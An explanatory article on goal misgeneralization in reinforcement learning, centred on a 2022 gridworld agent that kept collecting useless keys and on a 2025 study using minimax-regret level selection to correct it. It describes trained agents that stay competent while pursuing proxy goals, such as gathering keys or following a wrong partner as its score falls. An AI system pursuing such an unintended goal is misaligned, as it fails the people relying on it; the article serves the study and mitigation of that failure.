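# Gridworld agents that overvalue instrumental items such as keys and shields

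## Rewards, means and ends in a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings return a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. A program trained this way may keep doing what helped it earn reward in training, even when it no longer helps. Three small experiments in simple simulated worlds show this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), an agent kept collecting keys it could not use. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), one agent kept picking up shields when no monsters were left, and another cut down trees faster than they grew back.

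The reward was correct each time, in the sense that an agent that earned as much of it as possible over the long run would have done what the designers wanted. Keys and shields are instrumental items, meaning objects that earn no reward themselves but help the agent earn it. Felling a tree, by contrast, did earn reward, though felling at full speed stopped being worthwhile. Following one key through training helps show how an agent can end up overvaluing an instrumental item.

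### How a key comes to be worth something

A gridworld is a simulated world of square cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time. In one example, the gridworld is a maze with a key and a locked chest. The agent picks up the key by walking onto it, and opening the chest uses the key up. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, gives a reward of 1 at the step when the chest opens and 0 at every other step. An episode is one run through the maze. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does, usually by giving each possible move a probability.

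Training does not aim at the reward of the next step. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over the episode. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, write the discounted form of the return as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward at the next step, R₂ the reward at the step after, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The choice of γ matters a good deal. If the chest opens on the twentieth step from now, its reward of 1 counts for γ¹⁹ today. With a discount factor of 0.9 that comes to about 0.14, and a distant chest hardly registers. With 0.999, the figure Langosco and colleagues used, it comes to about 0.98.

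A value estimate is the agent's learned prediction of the return it will get from a given situation. Reward and value can differ greatly. Sutton and Barto give the example of an agent moving at random on a five-by-five grid where only two squares give a positive reward, one of 10 and the other of 5. The square between them never gives a positive reward, but its value is 4.4 because an agent there will often move onto one of the two.

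The key gets its value in the same way. The value of a situation equals the reward expected at the next step plus the discounted value of the situation that follows, so value travels backwards from the chest. Suppose the agent, key in hand, opens the chest for the first time. The reward of 1 pulls up the estimate for the situation just before. On later runs that raised estimate pulls up the one before it, and so on back along the corridor to the cell where the key lay. For an agent that wastes no steps, the estimates settle at these figures:

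| Situation | Steps until the chest opens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Key in hand, beside the chest | 1 | 1 |
| Key in hand, one cell further back | 2 | 0.999 |
| Key in hand, chest 20 steps away | 20 | 0.98 |
| Key 10 steps away, chest 20 steps beyond it | 30 | 0.97 |
| Chest locked, no key anywhere in the maze | never | 0 |
| Key in hand, no chest left | never | 0 |

Holding a key is worth about 0.98 when the chest is 20 steps away, even though the environment has never given any reward for a key. This value is correct, because if the agent lost the key and the maze had no other, its expected return would fall from 0.98 to zero.

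The last row can cause trouble because its value of 0.98 depends on the key and the chest together, and is correct only while there is a chest to open. A second key also adds nothing in a maze with one chest. If the agent makes a 30-step detour to fetch it, the chest opens on step 50 instead of step 20, and the return drops from 0.98 to 0.95. The loss is small because the discount factor is so close to 1, so training only weakly discourages wasted steps.

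Whether a trained agent's estimate of a key's value falls to zero when the true value does depends on what the agent could learn in training. A neural network computes the estimate from a picture of the maze. Suppose that in every training maze a chest still remained whenever the agent held a key. One network might learn that a key is worth 0.98 if a chest remains, while another might learn that a key is always worth 0.98. Both would make the same predictions on every training picture, so no amount of further training on the same mazes would separate them.

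### What the agent carries out of training

Many agents of this kind, including the key-collecting one, have two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic whose value estimate helps train the actor. Training makes a move more likely in similar situations if it leads to a better outcome than the critic predicted, and less likely if the outcome is worse. When the agent picks up its first useful key, the predicted return jumps, and the steps that led to the key get some of the credit long before the agent opens a chest.

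After training, neither the critic nor the reward plays any part in choosing moves. The actor that Langosco and colleagues trained takes in the pixels of the current screen and outputs a move, with no memory of earlier screens. It does not look up the reward for keys or check whether they are still useful. Reward shaped the actor's connections during training, and those connections stay the same even when the conditions that produced them no longer hold.

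Langosco and colleagues found direct evidence that an actor does not simply follow its critic. They trained an agent on CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which the agent runs to the right past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end, next to a wall, and the critic learned to give its highest values to positions beside that wall. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right, away from the positions its critic rated highest, in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Inferring an agent's preferences from its value estimates is therefore risky, because the estimates are evidence about how training went, and the actor may have learned something else.

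Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a more general version of this argument. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and that a trained agent need not be seeking reward. He imagines an AI whose training has reinforced thoughts about trash, and which then finds a button that delivers reward directly. Because nothing in its history has reinforced thoughts about getting reward, Turner sees no reason for it to go for the button. One reply, in the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, is that training can produce an agent that itself learns within an episode, and that Turner's thesis may fail for such agents. The objection is fair in general but hardly applies to the key collector, which has no memory and does not receive reward as an input, and so has nothing to learn from while it plays.

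An agent that can observe its reward may still ignore it. Shah and colleagues tested an agent in a three-dimensional world where it had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, and kept following it even as it could observe its score falling further below zero.

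### When the world changes after training

The swapped partner is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets later. In the maze, the shift might simply be more keys and fewer chests. An agent can also cause a shift through its own success, such as by killing the last monster or thinning out the forest.

An agent can fail after a distribution shift in more than one way. In a capability failure, it no longer acts competently towards any goal. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, for example, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent but acts as if pursuing a goal other than the intended one, although its training reward was correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues,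 2022) describes this as the agent's capabilities generalising while its goal does not. When the sphere agent followed the wrong partner, it still steered around obstacles and reached sphere after sphere. This competence made its score worse than that of an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

The two research groups define goal misgeneralization slightly differently. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to do the intended task in the new setting, and they call it a capability failure if the agent can't. The extra condition seems right for the key agent, because if it could no longer open chests, we could infer little about its goal from its preference for keys.

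A badly specified reward can produce the same outward behaviour as goal misgeneralization. Suppose the designer of the maze had added a bonus of 0.1 for every key to speed up learning. An agent that then collected useless keys would be doing what it was rewarded for. Sutton and Barto warn against such bonuses because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways of taking them while losing the game. They advise rewarding only the intended goal and leaving the agent to discover how to reach it. The key experiment rewarded only chests, as this advice recommends, but the agent still collected useless keys. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how well the agent scores on the reward its designers wrote. An agent with a badly specified reward does something unintended and scores well, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly.

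This can happen only if there is a proxy goal that requires nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. "Collect keys" is a proxy for "open chests" wherever chests are plentiful, since the agent soon uses almost every key to open one. Training must also be varied enough to teach general skills, or the agent will only memorise sequences of moves that fail in a new maze. Neither condition guarantees that the agent learns the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect it to do so more often when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features of the scene or because the agent makes progress towards it more often. An agent reaches a key before the chest it opens, so an agent that is still unskilled will find many more keys than it uses.

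### Means, ends and rules of thumb

Saying that an agent acts as if it had a goal does not specify what happens inside it. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue one. Formal definitions of goal-directed behaviour exist, but ordinary language is enough to describe the problem.

A means is something an agent pursues because of what it leads to. For example, people carry umbrellas to keep dry, and most leave them at home when the sky is clear. An end is something an agent pursues for itself, and writers on AI often call it a terminal goal. A means can turn into an end, as in the familiar case of the miser, who first wanted money for what it buys and came to want it for itself. If he can't get money one way, he looks for another, and he will go without food or a warm house to keep what he has.

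A heuristic is a rule of action that works in the conditions where an agent learned it, and that the agent follows without considering why it works. Someone who walks into a dark room during a power cut and presses the light switch is following a heuristic, but pressing it doesn't show that they value switches.

The key collector could be like the miser or like the person at the switch, since either kind of agent would walk up to a useless key and take it. If keys had become an end for it, some part of its network would identify keys as the goal and direct its movements towards them, even at the expense of chests. If it was following a heuristic, it may need only the rule "when a key is in view, move towards it". In a maze with plenty of chests, that rule barely reduces reward, so training would have done little to remove it.

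A value estimate is by definition a prediction of return, so a high estimate for an item does not settle whether the agent treats that item as a means or an end. If the critic still gives a key a value of 0.98 when no chest is left, it has made a bad prediction about a means, which is different from treating the key as an end. The claim that these agents "overvalue" their items can refer to either.

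Did these agents come to want the items for their own sake? Or did they keep a rule that no longer fitted?

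## The key-collecting agent of 2022

In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a maze in which an agent might learn to pursue keys for their own sake. Nobody reported training an agent that made this mistake until two years later. Langosco and colleagues, who later built the maze, credit Barnett with the idea.

### The proposal of 2019

Barnett's game has the same basic rules as the maze with one key and one chest, but it has many of each. Any key opens any chest, and the agent can carry any number of keys. An agent without a key can walk over a chest, but nothing happens.

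Barnett wanted keys to be scarce in training and chests plentiful, so that the agent would have to search for keys but would usually run into chests along the way. He also suggested keeping training episodes short enough that the agent would almost never run out of keys to look for. The test mazes would instead have many keys and few chests. An agent that had learned to gather keys would keep gathering them and earn almost no reward. Barnett compared this to the human appetite for calories, which were scarce in the ancestral environment. People still crave them now that food is plentiful, sometimes so much that it harms their ability to have children.

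A low score in the test might only mean that the agent had got lost, so Barnett wanted to put it in a maze much larger than any it had trained in. If it found its way around and picked up many keys but opened few chests, incompetence could not explain the low score. He also planned to hand-code two programs, one that collected keys as efficiently as possible and one that opened as many chests as possible, and see which the trained agent resembled more.

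Barnett's original, more ambitious aim was to produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. One reader doubted that key collecting would show this, since a very simple policy might collect keys without searching for anything. Barnett agreed and said this was why he wanted the comparison with the two hand-written programs. Langosco and colleagues did not pursue this aim, and they state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

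Another reader expected the failure mainly in agents that could see only part of the maze. An agent that saw the whole maze, he argued, could easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, and this policy would still work when keys became plentiful. An agent that saw only the five-by-five patch around it would have to explore, and would need a memory to keep track of where it had been. It would learn to pick up any key it saw, which would do no harm in training because it would normally pass a chest and use the key before finding another. In the test, the same habit would fill its inventory with keys.

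### Building the maze

Koch, Langosco and colleagues first reported the experiment in a 2021 preprint, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco and colleagues published the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. The preprint used the term "objective robustness failure" for what the published version calls goal misgeneralization.

The researchers adapted Heist, an arcade-style game from the Procgen suite. Procgen games generate their levels by program so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In the original Heist, the player steals a gem from behind coloured locks, using keys scattered around a maze, according to the suite's package page, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*. The adapted version has keys and chests instead and follows Barnett's rules. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test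 mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

Opening a chest removes one chest and one key, and picking up a key only moves it from the floor to the inventory. The difference between the number of chests and the number of keys therefore stays the same throughout an episode. The table below tracks this difference through two mazes, using invented numbers because Langosco and colleagues give only the ratios of chests to keys.

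| Moment in the episode | Keys, on the floor or in hand | Locked chests | Keys with no chest to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maze, at the start | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Training maze, after two chests | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Training maze, after three chests | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Test maze, at the start | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Test maze, after two chests | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Test maze, after three chests | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the ratio held in every training maze, the agent never encountered a surplus key. It also never saw a maze with one chest left and keys still uncollected, so training could not have taught it to stop collecting keys once it had enough.

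Keys are still an imperfect proxy here, unlike the proxies in the paper's other experiments. In CoinRun, an agent could always get the coin during training by running to the far end of the level. In this experiment, an agent that only gathered keys would earn nothing unless it happened to cross a chest while holding one. The trained agent scored well in training, so it must have learned something about chests too.

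Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far a single update can change the policy. With their settings, the training objective did not improve further when an update shifted the probability of a move by more than about 20%. Training ran for 200 million steps over 100,000 mazes, an average of 2,000 steps per maze, and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

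The network was feedforward, meaning information passes through it once, from picture to move. Because the agent had no memory, it could tell it was carrying a key only from the inventory, which the game draws in the top right corner of the screen.

### What the agent did

In mazes with many keys, the agent went out of its way to gather all of them before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys could never open anything. Langosco and colleagues describe its apparent goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests".

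Occasionally the agent headed for the inventory display, which showed the keys it already had. It spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, even though there was a chest it could have opened.

Langosco and colleagues do not explain this behaviour, but the design of their convolutional network suggests a likely cause. Such a network applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture, so it can respond to a key drawn in the corner much as it does to a key on the floor of the maze. This confusion would have done little harm in training, where the agent had few keys to carry and always had another chest to go to. In the test, the agent could collect keys until the only ones left in the picture were those in the corner.

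The episode shows how strongly pictures of keys attracted the agent. It is weaker evidence about the agent's goal, because mistaking an icon for an object is a failure of perception, and an agent stuck this way is no longer collecting anything. The detours for real keys better fit the definition of goal misgeneralization, because the agent found its way through unfamiliar mazes and reached one key after another.

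The prediction about agents with a full view did not hold up. Langosco and colleagues do not state how much of the maze each picture showed, but the agent very probably saw all of it, since an agent with no memory could hardly have found every key through a small window. It still collected too many keys. The reader was right that such an agent could have learned to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest. But training did little to favor that policy over one that gathered keys more greedily, since both would have opened about as many chests. His other claim, that an agent with a narrow view and a memory would fail more readily, remains open because the researchers did not train one.

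In a caption in the preprint, Langosco and colleagues wrote that the agent "more highly values collecting keys than opening chests". In the conference version, they wrote that it "routinely prioritizes" collecting the keys. The later wording is safer because they examined the critic's value estimates only in CoinRun, where the actor and critic had learned different things. For the key collector, they observed what the agent did, and no published measurement shows what return its critic predicted from a useless key. Several descriptions of its goal fit the same behaviour, including "collect all the keys, then open the chests".

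### What a detour costs

An agent with enough time can pick up every key in the maze and still open every chest, so its undiscounted return is the same as if it had ignored the surplus keys. Langosco and colleagues point out that collecting them lowers the return only when it is discounted.

The discount factor was 0.999. Suppose that a useless key lies at the end of a dead end, 50 steps off the agent's route. Fetching it takes 100 steps there and back, which multiplies the value of each later reward by 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The detour therefore reduces the value of every chest the agent has yet to open by nearly 10%.

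How much this matters overall depends on when the agent makes the detour. For example, an efficient agent in a maze with three chests might open them on steps 20, 40 and 60, receiving a reward of 1 for each.

| What the agent does | Steps on which chests open | Chests opened | Discounted return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no detour | 20, 40, 60 | 3 | 2.89 | none |
| Makes a 100-step detour before the last chest | 20, 40, 160 | 3 | 2.80 | 3% |
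| Makes a 100-step detour before the first chest | 120, 140, 160 | 3 | 2.61 | 10% |
| Opens two chests, then chases the inventory display | 20, 40, never | 2 | 1.94 | 33% |

Gathering the spare keys before opening the last chest, which the paper reports as typical, reduces the agent's training reward by only about 3% in this example. Chasing the display reduces it by a third, but the agent did this only occasionally.

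This makes the paper's only numbers for the experiment harder to interpret. Langosco and colleagues plot the agent's average return during training in mazes with many chests and in mazes with many keys, and they describe the return in the key mazes as much lower. Detours alone are unlikely to explain a large gap. If the plotted return is undiscounted, detours don't reduce it as long as the agent still opens every chest, and if it is discounted, they would have to delay every chest by almost 700 steps to halve it.

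Something else must have lowered the score. The agent's interest in keys may have led it to leave chests unopened, either because it was chasing the display or because the episode ended while it was still looking for keys. But the test mazes may also have offered less reward. The number of keys limits how many chests an agent can open in training, while the number of chests is the limit in the test. If the training mazes had four keys and eight chests, and the test mazes had four keys and two chests, the ratios would be as reported and a perfect agent would still earn half as much in the test. Langosco and colleagues do not give the numbers of keys and chests, so the curves cannot show how much of the gap came from the agent's behaviour.

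The paper includes no second agent trained from the start in mazes with many keys. Such an agent's return would show roughly how much reward those mazes offered, and the key collector's shortfall could then be measured against it.

### Measurements that are missing

The evidence for the key collector is mainly what the researchers saw it do, which they illustrate with videos. They give counts for their other experiments. In one, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They give no count of the surplus keys the key collector picked up, the chests it left locked, or the episodes it lost to the inventory display, so "occasionally" could mean one episode in five or one in a hundred.

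The comparison with Barnett's two hand-written programs is also missing. Procgen builds the original Heist maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects cells without creating loops. If the adapted version kept this layout, there is only one route between any two points, and an agent cannot walk around a key that lies in its way. Even a program that pursued only chests would then pick up some keys it didn't need. Showing that the trained agent collected too many would require knowing how many such a program collects in the same mazes.

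The same comparison would show where the agent stood between the two extremes. A pure key collector opens a chest only when one lies on its route. The trained agent apparently did more than that, at least in training, but the phrase "sometimes visiting chests" doesn't specify how much more. An agent that always opened the last chest after gathering the keys would still succeed at opening chests, though slowly. If it usually left that chest locked, the case that it was pursuing the wrong goal would be much stronger.

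Barnett's test in a much larger maze is also missing. This matters less, because an agent that can collect every key in a new maze has already shown that it can navigate.

Langosco and colleagues developed a formal test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal, but they did not apply it to this agent. The test compares two explanations of an agent's path. One assumes that the agent is pursuing a goal and averages over many possible goals. The other assumes that it follows a fixed rule for choosing actions from its observations and averages over many possible rules. If the first explanation makes the observed path more probable, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. In a 20-by-20 gridworld with scripted paths, the test gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and about 7% for the path of a policy that got lost. The researchers concede that the calculation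 soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

They write that goals other than the ones they name might explain the same behaviour, but that the existence of one plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. They later tested rival explanations for the CoinRun agent, but not for the key collector.

### Repeating the experiment

According to the conference version, the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across ten random seeds, so it was not an accident of one training run. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the network's starting connections. The claim covers all the experiments together, and there are no figures for how much the ten key collectors differed from one another.

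Langosco and colleagues published their code and videos, but no other group seems to have published an exact repeat of the experiment with keys. The closest follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), studied the choice between the yellow gem and the red line. It started from the original code and settings, then moved to a simplified version of the maze that made it practical to train more than 1,000 agents and evaluate them over more than 10 million episodes.

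Langosco and colleagues had interpreted the agent's choice of the yellow gem as a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found, more narrowly, that the agents had learned to detect their target through one particular colour channel of the image. Which channel they used was arbitrary, and changing only the random seed and retraining could reverse an agent's preference.

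The key collector probably varies less from seed to seed than the agent that could follow either colour or shape. Nothing in that agent's training favoured one over the other, whereas every agent that earned reward in the key maze had to learn to fetch keys first. How the key collector behaves once it has more keys than it needs could well vary between seeds, because no training maze put it in that position. Ten agents are enough to show that the failure is not a fluke, but too few to estimate how often it would occur.

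The 2022 result is therefore best read as an early demonstration, in a small network trained on pictures of a maze, that this kind of failure can happen. It does not measure how likely or how severe the failure is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the environment on a 13-by-13 grid and specified how many keys and chests each kind of level contained.

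## Keys and chests when a few training levels correct the agent

The 2022 agent never trained in a maze with spare keys. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied how many such mazes it takes to stop an agent from collecting too many keys. They rebuilt the game, varied how often these mazes appeared in training, and compared the usual way of choosing training mazes with methods that search for the mazes an agent handles worst.

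### Rebuilding the game

A level is a maze with fixed positions for the walls, keys, chests and the agent's start. Ordinary levels in the rebuilt game have 3 keys and 10 chests. The rest have 10 keys and 3 chests, so at least seven keys are useless. These are distinguishing levels, meaning levels in which pursuing the proxy goal reduces reward.

The proxy goal in this study is a reward function that gives 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η (eta) is between 0 and 1. The researchers never trained an agent on this reward and used it only to describe the mistake they expected. In an ordinary level, an agent maximizing it would fetch keys a little too early but would still open chests. In a level with 10 keys, the same agent would make long detours for keys it could not use.

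Picking up a second key before opening a chest is sometimes the better choice, though. Suppose an agent with one key is 20 steps from two neighbouring chests, and a second key lies two cells off the route, halfway along. If the agent fetches the key on the way, it opens the chests on steps 24 and 25, for a discounted return of 1.95. If it goes back for the key after opening the first chest, it opens them on steps 20 and 45, for a return of 1.94. The best order depends on the layout, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues sorted levels by their numbers of keys and chests. This sorting is approximate because in some levels with 10 keys, for instance, all the keys may lie on the way to the chests, so collecting them adds no steps.

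The new design removes several doubts about the 2022 experiment:

- **Equal rewards.** An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so a lower score in levels with many keys does not simply reflect fewer chests to open.
- **Ways around keys.** Each cell of the 13-by-13 grid has a 25% chance of being a wall. Mazes built like this usually have loops, so the agent can often walk around a key it does not need.
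- **A separate inventory.** The agent receives five grids of yes-or-no values, which mark the walls, its own position, the chests, the keys on the floor and the keys it carries. It has much less reason to mistake a carried key for one on the floor.

An episode ends when the agent has opened as many chests as the number of keys and chests allows, or after 128 steps. The generator does not check that the agent can reach every key and chest, so even a perfect agent would sometimes open fewer than three.

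The learning method is largely the same as in 2022, but the researchers trained each agent for 400 million steps. They repeated each condition with five random seeds.

### Sampling levels from a fixed mix

The standard training method is domain randomization. A generator produces a batch of random levels, a fixed share of which are distinguishing levels. The agent plays the batch, PPO updates the policy, and the generator produces a new batch with the same mix. The agent's mistakes don't affect which levels come next.

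Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method can leave the proxy goal in place if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Their first theorem uses four quantities:

- α (alpha) is the share of distinguishing levels in training.
- β (beta) is their share after training, and is larger than α.
- C is a loss that an agent perfectly pursuing the proxy goal can exceed in any distinguishing level.
- ε (epsilon) is how far below the best possible average return training may stop.

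Write V(π) for the average return of a policy π, and V* for the best average return any policy could achieve on the same levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, then there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training and for which

V(π) ≥ V* − ε on the training levels, and

V(π) < V* − βC on the later levels.

This policy is good enough to be accepted as the result of training, but it loses more than βC on average afterwards.

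The policy does as well as possible in every ordinary level because the two goals agree there. In a distinguishing level it loses at most 1, the whole range of returns, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1 level in 10,000 is distinguishing, failing all of them lowers the average return by at most 0.0001. Opening a chest one step late lowers the return by about 0.001 with a discount factor of 0.999. Training that stops within 0.0001 of the best possible average may therefore never correct the agent.

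Levels that are rare in training can still be numerous. Each batch contained 32,768 steps spread over 256 parallel runs, so 400 million steps would cover roughly 3.1 million levels if every run received a new level in each batch. The table applies this total to the shares the researchers tested, with returns scaled between 0 and 1.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels met in training | Greatest possible average loss from failing them all |
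|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 30 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 300 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | about 30,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | about 300,000 | 0.1 |

The theorem shows only that a bad policy can pass, not that training will find it. The policy an agent learns also depends on factors the theorem doesn't cover, such as how the agent sees the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed this in another of their games, where an agent has to reach a piece of cheese that usually lies on a dish. When they marked the dish's position in several grids instead of one, agents trained by domain randomization became much more likely to go to the dish and ignore the cheese.

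### Letting an adversary choose the levels

The alternative is to show the agent more of the levels it handles badly. This requires a measure of how badly it is doing, and low return is a poor one, because some levels offer little reward to anyone. The researchers used regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's average return there:

G(π; θ) = V*(θ) − V(π; θ)

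where θ (theta) is the level. If the best possible return is 2.8 and the agent averages 0.9, its regret is 1.9. If the agent's start is walled in, both numbers are zero and so is the regret.

The training objective is minimax expected regret, which means training looks for the policy with the smallest expected regret under the worst mix of levels an adversary can choose. An agent that fails 1 level in 10,000 loses 0.0001 on average under the fixed mix. But an adversary can choose a mix made up entirely of such levels, raising the average loss to as much as 1, however rarely the generator produces them.

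The second theorem turns this into a guarantee. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then

V(π) ≥ V* − ε

on every mix of levels drawn from the same set, including whatever mix the agent meets after training. The reason is that the agent sees the whole maze, so a policy that plays every level perfectly must exist. That policy has zero regret everywhere, which makes zero the lowest achievable worst case. A policy within ε of it can't lose more than ε anywhere. The converse is also true, since any policy that stays within ε of the best on every possible mix also meets the minimax regret objective.

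The guarantee weakens when an agent sees only part of the maze. Two levels may then look the same but require different moves, so no policy can avoid regret in both. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary may eventually choose only levels where regret cannot be reduced. The agent then learns nothing more from those levels, even if it could still improve on others. This problem does not affect the key game as Abdel Sadek and colleagues built it, but it would matter for a key collector with a limited view.

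Minimizing regret also works better than maximizing the agent's worst return, because an adversary that looks for low returns will choose unsolvable levels. Agents trained this way in the key game did badly even in ordinary levels. In a related maze where the agent looks for cheese, typically about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels from the generator.

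Searching every mix of levels is impractical, so the researchers tested two approximations. In both, the "adversary" is a procedure that stores 4,096 levels, ranked by regret.

The first approximation is robust prioritized level replay, or replay for short. In some rounds it generates new random levels, lets the agent play them without learning, and estimates the agent's regret in each. In the other rounds it draws levels from a store of high-regret levels, trains the agent on them, and updates their regret estimates. Once the agent has learned to handle a level, the regret for that level falls and another level replaces it in the store.

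The second is ACCEL, which adds an editing step. After each round of training, it copies the levels the agent has just played and makes 12 small random changes to each copy. A change might add or remove a wall, or move the starting point, a key or a chest. ACCEL then estimates the agent's regret in each copy and stores the copies with high regret. In the main experiments, no edit changed the number of keys or chests, so a copy of a level with 10 keys also had 10 keys. ACCEL could therefore produce many distinguishing levels from a single one.

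### How many levels it took

With domain randomization, agents kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. The threshold was also high in the maze with cheese in one corner, but about 1% was enough when the cheese was on a dish. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had prevented the failure by making 2% of the training levels distinguishing.

Part of the reason may be that collecting useless keys reduces the return only slightly. An agent that gathers every key and opens its three chests on the last three steps before the limit still earns 2.64, compared with 2.89 for an agent that opens them on steps 20, 40 and 60. The delay reduces the return by about 9%. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, the average return falls by less than 0.1%, about the same as if the agent opened every chest one step late. If 10% are distinguishing, it falls by about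 0.9%, which gives PPO a stronger training signal.

A fall much larger than 9% would mean the agent had left chests locked when time ran out. An agent competently pursuing the proxy goal would not do that, because the proxy goal also rewards opening chests. Such a fall would suggest that the agent valued keys, relative to chests, even more than the proxy goal implies, or that it had trouble finding chests when there were few of them.

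Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two checks to rule out general incompetence. First, agents trained on any mix that included ordinary levels did well in ordinary levels, so they could navigate and open chests. Second, in levels with many keys, agents with low returns carried more keys on average over an episode. The second check is not conclusive, because an agent that fails to find chests will also be left holding keys.

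The comparison with agents trained only on distinguishing levels, which the 2022 study lacked, is more useful. It shows what return the same network can reach in those levels and roughly how many keys the agent carries when it does. These agents did less well in ordinary levels, where keys are scarce. Training on either kind of level could leave an agent poorly prepared for the other.

The adversarial methods could do much better than domain randomization, depending on how the researchers measured regret. They tried an exact measure and an estimate. The exact measure requires the best possible return in each level, which they computed by brute force. An agent can use 3 keys in 6 orders, choose and order 3 of 10 chests in 720 ways, and interleave keys and chests in 5 ways so that it always has a key when it reaches a chest. That gives 21,600 sequences, and the program picks the one with the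 highest return. The estimate instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved in the level.

| How training levels were chosen | Result in the key game |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Agents over-collected keys until about 10% of levels were distinguishing |
| Replay, exact regret | Agents stopped over-collecting at a lower share than with domain randomization |
| ACCEL, exact regret | Agents stopped over-collecting at every share tested above zero, down to 1 in 100,000 |
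| Replay, estimated regret | The method did not increase the share of distinguishing levels |
| ACCEL, estimated regret | Agents did worse than with domain randomization |

Even when only 1 in 100,000 generated levels had many keys, ACCEL with exact regret corrected the agent. The generator would have supplied only about 30 such levels in the whole run, but ACCEL copied and edited them to produce enough training. The adversarial methods took about 110 minutes per run on one graphics processor instead of 60.

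Longer training with a fixed mix of levels is probably not a substitute for the adversarial methods. The researchers tested this only with the cheese on a dish. When 1 level in 1,000 was distinguishing, agents gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps. With rarer distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most adversarial methods achieved in 200 million. Longer training should still help somewhat according to the first theorem, because it should bring the agent closer to the best average return and so reduce ε.

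### When the adversary misjudges regret

The estimate fails because an agent that has never done well in a level has no high return to be compared with. Take an agent that usually opens one chest in a level with 10 keys, as in this example with invented numbers:

| | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Agent's best return so far | 2.8 | 1.0 |
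| Agent's average return | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| True regret | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Estimated regret | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The adversary chooses the ordinary level when it should choose the distinguishing one, because the more consistently the agent fails at a level, the less room for improvement there seems to be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that chance successes are especially unlikely in a level with 10 keys because it has so few chests. In an ordinary level, even a clumsy agent with a key will soon run into a chest.

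They suggest that ACCEL was harmed more than replay because it had more freedom to change levels, so the faulty estimates could misdirect it further. Each edited copy's short history may also have contributed, since the best result from a few attempts is a poor estimate of the best possible result.

This is a serious limitation because designers can compute the best possible return for few tasks outside simple games. ACCEL succeeded with exact regret, but its adversary had information that designers will usually lack. The researchers propose training a second agent to estimate the best return, or using the critic's predictions.

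Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, take up the idea of using the critic. In their mazes, a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal, and the agent needs a key to open it. The agent can ignore the key in most random mazes, and those where it can't are rare and hard. Mead and colleagues make the same criticism of estimates based on the best return so far, which can identify a level as worth training on only after the agent has had at least one good run in it.

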